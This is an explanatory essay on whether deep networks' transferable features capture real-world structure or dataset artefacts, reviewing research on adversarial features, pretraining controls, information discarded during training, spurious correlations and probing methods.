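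They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is *useful* if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is *robust* if the average stays above zero when an adversary makes the worst permitted change to each picture. Suppose the worst change lowers y·f(x) by 0.5. A feature with an average of 0.9 falls to 0.4, so it is robust. A feature with an average of 0.2 falls to −0.3, so it helps on ordinary pictures but, on average, points to the wrong class after the adversary's changes.

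To see whether such fragile features are enough for learning, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. They took an ordinary picture, say of a dog, and chose another class, say "cat".
2. They changed the pixels very slightly until a trained network classified the picture as a cat.
3. They labelled the picture "cat", although people would still call it a dog.
4. They trained a new network on many such pictures and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

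In one version, they chose the new class at random. The new network scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, compared with 95.3% after normal training. Visible features might explain a little of the 63.3%, because the changes can slightly strengthen visible signs of the new class.

Another version rules that explanation out by giving every image in an original class the same new label. If every dog is labelled "cat", a network that learns from visible features will call ordinary dogs cats. The new network still scored 43.7%, far above the 10% expected from guessing. On a set of larger photographs from ImageNet, it scored 64.4%.

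These results are strong evidence that networks can learn from predictive patterns that people don't notice. They don't show that every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran built some that don't, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one set of weights. We also can't tell from these results whether the patterns come from the objects or from how people collected the pictures, because the training and test pictures came from the same dataset.

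The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020), in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, accepts that networks may be detecting features that are "predictively useful, though inscrutable to humans". But he argues that we need a theory of artefacts to decide what such features are. They might be real patterns that people can't perceive, or products of the process that detects them.

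An artefact can still carry information. A metal filling, for example, can cause bright streaks in a CT scan. Nothing in the patient's jaw has the shape of the streaks, but someone who knows how the scanner works can infer from them that there is metal. The resizing traces are similar, since they reveal a file's original size but correspond to nothing in the scene. So we can't tell whether a feature is an artefact just from how well it predicts the label. We also need to know what produces it, and whether it still predicts the label when that process changes.

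### Do robust networks transfer better?

If fragile features mostly belong to the source dataset, removing them should do little harm to transfer and might improve it. Adversarial training discourages a network from using them by training it on pictures altered slightly to mislead it as much as possible. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), Salman and colleagues compared networks trained this way with ordinary ones. The adversarially trained networks were less accurate on ImageNet, but they consistently matched or beat the ordinary ones on 12 classification tasks and on finding and outlining objects.

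This suggests that some of what raises a network's ImageNet score doesn't help elsewhere, as the rival view predicts. But the features that remained were at least as useful on other tasks, which defenders of world features can cite as support. Neither inference is secure, because adversarial training changes the whole mix of features, not just the fragile ones. It also doesn't remove all shortcuts. A network could depend on a field of snow and still be robust, because tiny changes to the pixels can't hide the snow.

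### What a transfer test has to change

The two views can overlap, because some dataset statistics come from the world. Batterman and Woodward, in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, discuss photographs of woods and streams that Ruderman and Bialek analysed in the 1990s. The distribution of contrast stayed the same when they averaged the pixels over larger and larger blocks. Ruderman traced this kind of regularity to physical objects. Nearby pixels often belong to the same object and so have similar brightness, and objects appear in many sizes because they differ in real size and in distance from the camera. Batterman and Woodward report a similar regularity in image sets as different as handwritten digits and photographs of animals.

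A network that learned such statistics would have learned something about the world, and could probably reuse it on almost any set of pictures. But it might have no features for kinds of objects, such as dogs or trees. So transfer to a very different dataset doesn't show that a network has those features.

A test that separates the views must break the link between the object and whatever else might predict the label. Ramos and colleagues do this for processing traces. They classify a test picture by finding the training pictures whose activations in a network are most similar to its own, and they control which training pictures share its compression. In one condition only pictures with the correct label share it, and in another only pictures with wrong labels do. The traces can help or harm recognition, depending on how they line up with the labels. If the activations tracked only the object,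 the results would be the same in both conditions.

A simple scoring rule shows why. Suppose a network has to classify a picture of a dog, and it gives two pictures one point of similarity for showing the same animal and one for having the same compression. If only the other dog pictures share the test picture's compression, they score 2 and the cat pictures score 0, so the network gets the right answer. If only the cat pictures share it, both groups score 1 and the network has to guess. If every picture has the same compression, the dog pictures score 2 and the cat pictures score 1, so the network gets the right answer and the test doesn't reveal that it also relies on compression.

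The same method works for other suspected causes. To test for reliance on the camera, researchers can photograph the same objects with different cameras. Ramos and colleagues collected 730 pairs of such photographs. To test for reliance on backgrounds, researchers can vary animal and background independently. If the target's training data contain a shortcut of their own, the readout may learn it. The link between the shortcut and the label therefore has to be absent from the readout's training data, or absent or reversed in the test.

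Testing a network on a different dataset doesn't rule out the influence of shared collection habits if both datasets came from the same websites. Moving from everyday photographs to X-rays removes most of the shared photographers, websites and labelling habits, but it also changes the objects. If transfer fails, the network could have learned only about its dataset, or it could have learned about objects such as dogs and chairs, which don't appear in X-rays. Successful transfer would make shared collection habits a less likely explanation, but the network might have reused only general image statistics.

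## How much of the benefit of pretraining comes from learned content

Both sides of the dispute over whether transferable features reflect the world or the dataset assume that transfer works because of those features. But pretraining also gives a network extra training time and leaves its weights at sizes that may make further training smoother. If a pretrained network did better on X-rays only because of the size of its weights, its success would support neither view.

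Researchers test how much of the benefit comes from learned content by removing one ingredient of pretraining and measuring how much of the benefit remains. A pretrained network usually learns the target task faster and sometimes also ends up more accurate. Researchers measure both benefits, which have largely different causes.

### Training from scratch for longer

One control is to train the network without pretraining for longer. *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) did this with COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which a network has to find and outline objects. The paper scored networks by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding objects and placing boxes around them accurately. After 180,000 training steps, a network pretrained on ImageNet scored 40.3 and one that started from random weights scored 36.8. After 540,000 steps,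 the pretrained network scored 41.1 and the other scored 41.3.

The comparison was reasonably fair even with the second network's extra steps. The first network had already gone through more than a million ImageNet pictures about a hundred times, so the two processed roughly the same amount of data, measured in pixels.

The equal scores don't show that the pretrained network had learned nothing useful from ImageNet. As He and colleagues point out, a network that starts from random weights has to learn about edges and textures from the target photographs, while a pretrained one already has features for them. COCO may simply contain enough examples to learn the same things again. If so, pretraining should matter more when there are fewer examples, and it did:

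| COCO training photographs | Pretrained | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

With 1,000 photographs, the network trained from scratch eventually fitted its training examples as well as the pretrained one did, but what it learned didn't carry over to new photographs. Better training settings raised its score only to 5.4. So with very little data, pretraining not only saves time but also gives the network a better inductive bias.

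The number of labelled objects may matter more than the number of photographs. On another collection, PASCAL VOC, the network trained from scratch never caught up with the pretrained one, scoring 77.6 against 82.7, although it had 15,000 photographs. These photographs contain only 2.3 labelled objects on average, compared with about 7 in COCO, for a total of roughly 35,000. That total is between the roughly 25,000 objects in 3,500 COCO photographs, where training from scratch failed, and the 70,000 in 10,000 COCO photographs, where it succeeded.

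Pretraining also helped less when the target task depended on exact positions. When He and colleagues counted a box as correct only if it closely matched the object, networks trained from scratch scored about one point higher than pretrained ones. This makes sense if the benefit depends on what the network learns from the source task, because a network can classify an ImageNet picture without locating the object precisely.

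### Good starting weights without features

In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) tried to keep the convenient weight sizes of a pretrained network but remove its features. They replaced each layer's weights with random draws from a bell curve with the same mean and variance. Suppose three neighbouring weights are −1, 0 and 1, which together respond to a change from dark to light. Their replacements might be 0.9, −0.3 and −0.8, which are about the right size but no longer detect that edge.

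The target task was to identify eye disease from photographs of the retina. The score is the probability that a network ranks an eye that needs a specialist above one that doesn't, so guessing would score 50%. With the full set of about 250,000 training images, pretraining raised the score of ResNet-50 only from 96.4% to 96.7%. A network with about a twentieth as many weights scored 95.8% either way. With fewer images, ResNet-50 scored as follows:

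| Starting weights | 5,000 images | 10,000 images | 50,000 images | 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 94.6% | 94.8% | 95.7% | 96.0% |
| Random, with pretrained mean and variance | not tested | 94.4% | 95.5% | 95.8% |
| Ordinary random | 92.2% | 93.3% | 95.3% | 95.9% |

At 10,000 images, the mean and variance alone recovered 1.1 of the 1.5 points that pretraining added, and they also made training considerably faster. At 100,000 images, pretraining had hardly any benefit. The larger gain at 5,000 images seems to come partly from the size of ResNet-50, since pretraining added only 0.3 points to a network about a third as large. That smaller network scored 93.6% from random weights, better than ResNet-50 without pretraining.

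Raghu and colleagues also found that most of the speed gain from reusing learned features came from the lowest layers. They replaced the first layer with Gabor filters, striped patterns that respond to edges at particular angles and that an engineer can generate from a formula. These worked as well as the pretrained first layer, so some of the useful content is general enough to obtain without training on a million photographs.

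Neyshabur and colleagues instead kept the pretrained weights and changed the target images to make the learned features useless. They cut each image into square blocks, shuffled the blocks, and trained both pretrained and randomly initialised networks on the shuffled images. Large blocks leave parts of objects intact, while single-pixel blocks destroy all edges and shapes and preserve only the pixel values.

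As the shuffled image blocks got smaller, networks that started from random weights learned much more slowly, but the speed of pretrained ones changed relatively little. Their speed advantage can't have depended on recognising edges or objects. Neyshabur and colleagues attribute it to low-level statistics of the data, which shuffling preserves. The experiment seems equally compatible with the advantage coming from convenient weight sizes, which shuffling doesn't affect either.

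Final accuracy behaved differently. On photographs and clip art, the pretrained networks' relative advantage shrank as the blocks got smaller, which is what one would expect if it came from features for visual structure. On quick line drawings it didn't shrink in this way, so something other than those features must have been helping there.

The gains in speed and accuracy also arise at different times. Neyshabur and colleagues saved copies of a network throughout its ImageNet training and fine-tuned each one. Copies from about the tenth checkpoint onwards gave nearly the full gain in speed, but accuracy on photographs and clip art kept improving until about the sixtieth. For line drawings, which look least like ImageNet pictures, the gain in accuracy levelled off by the tenth.

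### Pretraining on random labels

Replacing pretrained weights with random ones that have the same mean and variance removes correlations between weights as well as features for objects. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2020) shows that a network can acquire useful correlations without learning to recognise anything.

Researchers trained networks on 20,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with randomly chosen labels, so that one frog might be labelled a truck and the next a ship. The networks could only get the answers right by memorising them. The researchers then fine-tuned the networks on 25,000 different pictures. These networks often learned the new labels faster than networks that started from random weights, even when the new labels were random too. The researchers had scaled the weights back to their original overall size, so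 weight size doesn't explain the difference.

The labels held no information, but the pictures still had regularities. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similarly bright, so small patches of a picture vary a lot in overall brightness and very little in fine checkerboard patterns. Statisticians describe such variation with *principal components*, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. Maennel and colleagues prove that, for data with a bell-curve distribution, training on random labels makes the first layer's weights vary along the same principal components as the data.

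The proof relies on symmetry. In a simplified form, with data centred on zero, it goes like this:

1. Flip the sign of every input along one principal component. The distribution of the data stays the same, because a bell curve is symmetric and the components are uncorrelated.
2. The distribution of the random starting weights also stays the same, and the labels are unrelated to the inputs.
3. Training therefore has to produce the same distribution of final weights as before the flip.
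4. But the flip reverses the sign of any correlation between the weights along this component and the weights along another.
5. A correlation that is equal to its own negative must be zero.

So the final weights are uncorrelated along the same directions as the data. The proof doesn't determine how much they vary in each direction. In experiments, the variance of the weights along a direction increased with the variance of the data along it up to a point, then decreased.

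To test whether this alignment explains the faster learning, Maennel and colleagues sampled random first-layer weights that had the same correlations as the learned ones. In a simple network, these weights reproduced almost the entire effect of pretraining on random labels. They then calculated starting weights for three layers directly from the images, without any pretraining. After 100 training steps on real labels, test accuracy was 40%, compared with 31% from an ordinary random start. After 1,000 steps, it was 56%, compared with 53%.

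This accounts for a head start, but not for the higher final accuracy that pretraining can bring. In the main example, networks pretrained on random labels had lower test accuracy on real labels than networks trained from scratch. With other settings, the pretraining slowed later learning because many units in the upper layers stopped responding to new pictures.

The learned correlations reflect something about the world, since Ruderman traced such regularities to physical objects, but they are far from being a feature that detects frogs.

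### Fractals, brackets and nonsense text

Networks pretrained with random labels still learn from real photographs. In *Pre-training without Natural Images*, Kataoka, Okayasu and colleagues (2021) removed the photographs too. They pretrained networks on fractals, which repeat similar shapes at different scales. A program generated both the images and their category labels from formulas, so the data contained no animals or furniture and didn't reflect photographers' habits. These networks didn't always match networks pretrained on human-labelled photographs, but in some settings they beat those pretrained on ImageNet or on Places, a dataset of scene photographs.

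In comparable experiments on language, described in *Learning Music Helps You Read*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020) trained networks on music, computer code or strings of matching brackets. They then trained only the parts that handle individual words on Spanish, keeping the rest of each network frozen. Networks first trained on any of these sources predicted Spanish text better than networks first trained on random sequences. In *Does Pretraining for Summarization Require Knowledge Transfer?*, Krishna and colleagues (2021) pretrained networks on documents made of random strings of letters. After fine-tuning, these networks summarised real documents nearly as well as networks pretrained on real text.

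On one reading of these results, pretraining supplies generic computation. To predict a closing bracket, a network has to store the opening bracket and retrieve it later. Both operations are useful for almost any sequence, just as copying is useful for summaries. The network would then have learned how to process data without learning anything about what the data describe.

The other interpretation is that the network learned an abstract structure that the source and target share. For example, a verb has to agree with a subject that may be several words back, much as a closing bracket has to match an earlier opening one. Kataoka and colleagues similarly justify pretraining on fractals by saying that fractals follow a natural law also found in real scenes.

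These readings overlap, because an operation is useful only if the data have a suitable structure, but they make different predictions. If shared structure is what matters, a source that resembles the target more closely should help more. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky compared brackets that nest inside each other, as clauses do in a sentence, with brackets that come in pairs but needn't nest. Both helped about equally. This counts against the idea that nesting transferred, but the networks might still have learned that items come in related pairs. A comparable test for fractals would use generated images that are equally numerous and equally hard to classify but don't repeat at different scales.

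Neither reading gives much support to the claim that these networks have features of particular things in the world. Brackets and language may share a structure, but a network can't learn what a dog is from brackets. The results also depend on the target task. A document to be summarised already contains the facts that the summary needs. The content of the source data has to matter when the task requires facts that the input doesn't contain. For example, a network pretrained on random letters could name the capital of France without a document only if it learned the answer from the target data.

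### What the controls leave for content to explain

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues ran a control on vision networks that comes close to isolating the effect of learned content. They randomly split the 1,000 ImageNet categories into two halves, A and B, each with about 645,000 images. They trained an eight-layer network on A, copied its lower layers into a new network with randomly initialized upper layers, and trained the whole new network on B. For comparison, they did the same with lower layers from a network already trained on B.

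Both networks started with pretrained lower layers and had the same amount of training. Their weights presumably had similar statistics too, since both were trained on similar pictures. The main difference was that one had learned from the pictures and labels in A. That network was on average 1.4 percentage points more accurate on B. Some of this gain may reflect regularities shared by the whole dataset, but it can't easily be explained by extra training or favorable weight statistics. The gain is small, but notable given how many target pictures there were.

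Yosinski and colleagues also froze the copied layers to see how general each one was. The first two layers from A worked almost perfectly on B. Performance fell as they copied more layers, but the comparison network also did worse with its middle layers frozen, even though those layers had been trained on B. The researchers attribute this to neighbouring layers having adapted to each other during training, in a combination that new upper layers couldn't relearn. A drop in accuracy with frozen features therefore doesn't always mean that the features were wrong for the target task. The comparison network recovered at layers six and seven, so the transferred network's loss of accuracy there came mainly from features that were too specific to A.

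To test how distance between tasks affects transfer, they also split ImageNet into man-made and natural things. With seven layers frozen, accuracy fell by 25 percentage points, compared with 8 for the random split. Even these distant features were better than random ones. Networks with three or more frozen random layers performed at about chance level, although different training settings might have improved them.

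*What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison from *Transfusion* with more datasets and more kinds of network. The table below shows the results for ResNet-50 and for DeiT-S, a *vision transformer* of similar size. Each cell gives the scores from ordinary random weights, random weights with the pretrained mean and variance, and the pretrained weights, in that order. Higher distances mean the images look less like ImageNet. The scoring method varies between datasets, so scores in different rows aren't directly comparable.

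| Target images | Number | Distance | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 25,333 | 141 | 0.664 / 0.635 / 0.795 | 0.576 / 0.607 / 0.824 |
| Mammograms | 10,239 | 155 | 0.919 / 0.933 / 0.957 | 0.907 / 0.895 / 0.949 |
| Retinas | 3,662 | 160 | 0.845 / 0.848 / 0.888 | 0.684 / 0.721 / 0.894 |
| Chest X-rays | 224,316 | 181 | 0.796 / 0.794 / 0.800 | 0.740 / 0.734 / 0.792 |
| Lymph node tissue | 327,680 | 202 | 0.948 / 0.959 / 0.960 | 0.921 / 0.916 / 0.962 |

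For ResNet-50 on lymph node tissue, pretraining added 0.012, and the mean and variance of the pretrained weights accounted for 0.011 of it. On skin lesions, pretraining added 0.131, while the mean and variance alone made the network worse. Matsoukas and colleagues conclude that *Transfusion* found a special case, in which reusing features helps little because the dataset is large and looks unlike ImageNet.

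The remaining gain may not all come from learned content, because pretrained weights also have the kind of correlations that Maennel and colleagues studied. But those correlations mainly made learning faster, and these scores measure the networks' best performance. Reused features seem the more likely explanation for a gain as large as 0.131.

The effects of distance and dataset size are hard to separate in this table because the two largest datasets are also the two least like ImageNet. But the benefit of pretraining grew when He and colleagues reduced the amount of data for the same task, and features transferred less well when Yosinski and colleagues increased the distance with roughly the same amount of data. Both distance and dataset size therefore seem to matter.

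The benefit of learned content also depends on the network's design. A convolutional network is built to combine neighbouring pixels, while a vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and has to learn which ones to combine. Pretraining improved DeiT-S, a vision transformer, on every dataset, and the mean and variance of the pretrained weights accounted for only a small part of the gain each time. Matsoukas and colleagues found that its early layers had learned from ImageNet to combine nearby patches as well as distant ones. Networks that started with only the pretrained mean and variance didn't learn from the medical images to focus on nearby patches. In a related test, transferring the first five of the transformer's twelve blocks worked about as well as transferring all twelve.

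Much of what DeiT-S gained from pretraining may therefore be the assumption that nearby parts of an image are related. On retinal images, pretraining raised its score from 0.684 to 0.894. ResNet-50, which has this assumption built in, reached 0.845 from random weights, which covers about three quarters of that gap. On skin lesion images, which look most like ImageNet's, it covered only about a third of the corresponding gap, which suggests that more specific features contributed there. These fractions are rough estimates because the two networks differ in other ways.

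### Whether fine-tuned networks still use their old features

If pretrained features are useful, a fine-tuned network should still use some of them, but features may also survive fine-tuning without being useful. Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a pretrained network on chest X-rays and compared their activations on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. In the first group of layers after the input layer, the similarity was 0.82, compared with 0.01 for two networks trained from random weights. Pretraining clearly had a lasting effect. However, Raghu and colleagues found that the lowest layer of a large network stays close to its starting point even when it starts from random weights, which contain no learned features.

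A more informative test is to reset one layer of a fine-tuned network to its starting weights and see whether performance falls. If it doesn't, the starting weights were already good enough for that layer. Matsoukas and colleagues found that networks with pretrained weights usually lost less performance in this test than networks that had started with only the mean and variance of those weights. The difference was smallest for ResNet-50 on X-rays and lymph node tissue, where pretraining had helped least. This fits the view that the larger gains came from reused features.

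In *Visualizing Transfer Learning*, Szabó, Katona and colleagues (2020) generated images that strongly activate individual units in a network pretrained on ImageNet, to see what those units detected before and after fine-tuning on photographs of celebrities. In the lower layers, units mostly kept their patterns and changed only the colours they responded to. In the middle layers, some detectors for parts of animal faces became detectors for parts of human faces with slight adjustments. But many of the face features in the upper layers had no visible predecessor, and some appeared after the network had trained on only a few hundred portraits. The researchers caution that people easily see meaning in ambiguous images, and they didn't measure how much the inherited and new features each contributed to accuracy.

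## Whether networks keep information their training task did not need

A pretrained network can reuse only the features it kept during pretraining. In the toy case, both networks learned to name shapes, but Network A kept only the shape while Network B also kept colour and size. Some theory and several experiments suggest that training makes real networks more like Network A. But other researchers have found that trained networks keep a good deal of information they did not need for predicting the training labels.

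### Why training might discard what the task doesn't need

The main theoretical argument for A uses the *information bottleneck*, a framework that Naftali Tishby and colleagues applied to neural networks. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, describes it as a trade-off between predicting the answer and compressing the input. In the notation used earlier, the best representation z of input x with answer y is the one that minimises

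I(x; z) − β I(z; y),

where β is the value of a bit about the answer relative to the cost of a bit about the input. Network A holds 1 bit, all of it about the answer, so it scores 1 − β. Network B holds 3 bits, of which only 1 is about the answer, so it scores 3 − β. A therefore wins at every β.

Ordinary training rewards right answers but doesn't penalise a network for keeping extra information about its input, so it isn't obvious why a network would discard any. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported in 2017 that networks discard information anyway. In their experiments, networks first learned the labels and then, over a longer second phase, lost information about the input.

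Saxe and colleagues disputed this in 2018, partly because of how researchers measure the information. If a network computes its activations from the input by a fixed formula, and no two inputs produce exactly the same activations, then the activations always identify the input and no information is lost. To get a measure of information that can fall during training, researchers divide the range of each activation into bins and treat all values in one bin as equal. If a unit's output must lie between −1 and 1, most outputs move towards the two ends as its weights grow during training. They land in the outermost bins, so the measured information drops. Many modern networks use units with no upper limit, and Saxe and colleagues found no compression phase in those. They also found that networks could do well on new examples without compressing.

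But they did find that when part of the input was irrelevant to the task, networks lost information about that part, even if their total information about the input was rising. This is the effect that matters for transfer, because the target task may depend on that part.

### Higher source scores, worse transfer

A network's *loss function* is the formula that scores its errors during training. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with nine losses or training penalties. They froze the networks and trained linear readouts for eight other image collections. The standard loss, softmax cross-entropy, gave the lowest accuracy on ImageNet and the best transfer to most of the other collections.

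To explain this, they measured how tightly each network grouped pictures of the same class. Let d_within be the average distance between the activations of two pictures from one class, and d_total the average distance between the activations of any two pictures. Class separation is 1 − d_within/d_total. It is 0 if activations within a class are as spread out as activations overall, and 1 if all pictures in a class have identical activations.

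| Training loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Food accuracy | Cars accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.349 | 74.6% | 60.3% |
| Softmax with a penalty on large outputs | 77.7% | 0.601 | 68.1% | 48.3% |
| Cosine softmax (compares only directions) | 77.9% | 0.641 | 62.0% | 36.7% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 39.8% | 15.3% |

Across the losses, the rank correlation between class separation and average transfer accuracy was −0.93. Because the losses also differ in other ways, Kornblith and colleagues varied one setting of a single loss, cosine softmax. Raising this setting from 0.05 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6%, but it increased class separation from 0.634 to 0.770 and reduced accuracy on cars from 38.6% to 25.7%. These networks are real counterparts to A and B because they score equally on the source task but keep different amounts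 of usable information.

The extreme case is *neural collapse*, which Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. If training continues after a network has labelled every training picture correctly, the activations for each class converge towards a single point, and the points for different classes spread out until they are equally far apart. A fully collapsed network would be Network A, because its last layer would give every picture of a beagle the same activations, and no readout of that layer could distinguish a sleeping beagle from a running one.

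In practice, networks don't go this far. With the standard loss on ImageNet, class separation peaked early in training and then fell. Differences that shrink are also not lost. If every difference within a class becomes ten times smaller, a readout with weights ten times larger can recover it, although engineers usually penalise large weights, as Kornblith and colleagues did. The losses changed only about the last third of the network. Fine-tuning changes those layers anyway, and after it, average accuracy on the eight collections was between 85.1% and 86.4% whichever loss the network was first trained with.

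### When two features predict the same label

In ordinary photographs, several features often predict the label, so a network may not need all of them. Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on images in which shape and colour each predicted the label perfectly. After training, a linear probe could decode colour almost perfectly but shape much less well. In some layers of AlexNet, shape was harder to decode than before training.

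They also tested what happens when one feature is harder to compute. Each input was a string of 32 ones and zeros. The first half carried an easy feature, which a linear readout could extract, and the second half carried a difficult one that depended on how digits combined. The network relied on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time and the difficult one matched it 90% of the time. A probe could read the difficult feature reliably only when the network was using it, and a more powerful probe did little better. Yet the probe could read single digits from either half with about 80% accuracy, even when that half was useless for the task. So the network kept some raw input that the task didn't require, but it didn't compute the difficult feature when it could do without it.

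Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, reached a more optimistic conclusion using Waterbirds, a set of pictures made by pasting birds onto backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear over water. They trained ResNet-50 on versions with different proportions of matching backgrounds. The scores below are for the combination of bird and background on which each network did worst:

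| Matching backgrounds in training | Test on ordinary backgrounds | Test on plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

The third network usually misclassified birds in unfamiliar places, but it recognised them almost as well as the first network once the background was removed. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network's output was roughly the sum of what the bird and the background would each produce alone. If a duck adds 1 point for "waterbird" and a forest subtracts 2, the total is −1 and the network answers "landbird". On a plain grey background, only the duck's point counts, so the network answers "waterbird". The worst score of a network trained on the 95% version rose from 74.9% to 92.9% when the researchers replaced only its last layer and trained the new one on pictures in which birds and backgrounds varied independently.

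In the version where 95% of the backgrounds match the bird, a network needs the bird to classify the remaining pictures correctly, but it could do without the background. In the version where all of them match, either the bird or the background is enough, and the network kept information about both. But these networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many kinds of bird, so the bird features may have been left over from pretraining.

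Kirichenko and colleagues got similar results without pretraining, using pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder to recognise in the bottom half. When the digit always predicted the label in training, networks classified pictures by the digit alone and scored 0% on pictures where the halves disagreed. A linear readout could still identify the bottom half with high accuracy if it showed another digit or an item of clothing. If it showed a photograph of a car or truck, the readout could do this only if the digit was occasionally wrong in training. This fits Hermann and Lampinen's result, because a photograph takes more computation to recognise than a digit.

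Retraining the last layer also doesn't always work. When Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tried it on medical images, the network remained susceptible to shortcuts (*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*).

### Objects and positions that no label names

The earlier example of a scene network that detects beds comes from Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. They trained a network on 2.4 million pictures, each labelled with one of 205 kinds of scene, such as bedroom or art gallery, but not with the objects in it. For each unit in a late layer, they collected the picture regions that activated it most and asked online workers to name what the regions had in common. More than half of the layer's 256 units responded to objects. Fifteen detected buildings, and six detected different types of lamp.

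Zhou and colleagues then asked why the network had detectors for these objects and not others. The number of units that detected an object correlated only moderately (0.54) with how common the object was in scene photographs, but much more strongly (0.84) with how many kinds of scene it was the best object for identifying. In another test, they removed regions from a picture one at a time for as long as the network still named the scene correctly. For bedrooms, the bed was among the last things left in 87% of cases. The detectors therefore helped the network with its source task, so they are intermediate structure learned without object labels rather than surplus information.

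Names for such units are less certain than they look. Räz discusses a later study in which a network that learned to recognise hangars and airfields seemed to have acquired an "airplane" unit, but the unit might instead detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Both descriptions fit the photographs of airfields, but they predict different responses to a photograph of a pipeline. Räz suggests using synthetic pictures to distinguish between such possibilities.

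Position, size and pose are better candidates for information the task doesn't need, because an object's category doesn't depend on them. Hong, Yamins and colleagues reported in 2016 that a network trained only to name categories held information about all three, and that this information became *easier* to read in later layers. This seems to contradict Hermann and Lampinen, who found that training made irrelevant features harder to read. The pictures may explain the difference. Hong and colleagues placed objects against complicated natural backgrounds, where a network has to separate an object from its surroundings before naming it, which also reveals the object's position. Hermann and Lampinen used simple pictures whose colours and textures were already readable in a network with random weights, so computing shape didn't need to make them more readable. If so, networks keep unneeded information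 mainly when it is a by-product of computing something the task requires.

### Grammar that a task could not use

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) had networks judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. They kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with any answer. They then trained a probe to tell past from present tense in other sentences.

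For one type of network, the probe scored 82.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. After training on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses, it scored 82.9%. The probe couldn't have succeeded by memorising verbs, because none of the verbs in its test sentences appeared in its training sentences.

Most of this information came from the word vectors the networks started with, which are lists of numbers for each word produced by earlier training on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues replaced these with random vectors and trained everything on the task alone, the probe's score fell to about 63%, again with little difference between the two versions. Even this score is weak evidence that training taught the network about tense, because random networks also preserve some of their input. And since every training sentence was in the past tense, training did not push the network to keep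 the distinction or to lose it.

A second experiment does test whether training removes a distinction that varies across the inputs. The inputs were pairs of strings made of the letters a and b, and the task was to say whether both strings began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a c at random into half the strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could detect it with accuracy well above chance. When the network had fewer units, its task score stayed about the same, but the c became harder to detect. Spare capacity therefore seems to be one reason networks keep information their task doesn't require.

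### Controls for a probe

Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed the *control task* in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* to measure how much a probe learned by itself. A comparison with an untrained network doesn't show this.

Suppose a probe identifies parts of speech. For the control, a researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "walk" might be an adjective wherever it appears. The same kind of probe then learns these labels from the same activations. Since the labels are arbitrary, the probe can do well only by memorising words. Its *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. A probe that scores 96% on the real task and 70% on the control provides much better evidence that the activations encode parts of speech than one that scores 97% and 92%. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective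 than probes with a hidden layer and about as accurate.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, a 2020 paper on probe design, objects that a control task is unlike real language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it always has the same label, so the ideal probe is one that only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that reached 74.5% on a control task and therefore looked unselective, although another test indicated the opposite. Activations that identify each word already contain what a probe needs to look up that word's random label, so high accuracy on the control doesn't show that the result came from the probe alone.

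A control is more informative when it targets a specific rival explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an activation from a language model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1, the real probes beat the controls by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, a margin that position can't explain.

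### Maps, dates and impossible events

Language models are trained to predict the next piece of text, a much broader task than most of the networks so far had, and probes have found correspondingly more information in them. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Meta's Llama-2 models the names of nearly 40,000 places around the world and trained linear probes to read latitude and longitude from the activations. They scored the probes by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. On places left out of the probes' training, probes of the largest model scored 0.91 for the world, 0.86 for the United States and 0.36 for New York City. A probe of the same model for the death years of historical figures scored 0.84. Probes with a hidden layer did hardly any better than linear ones.

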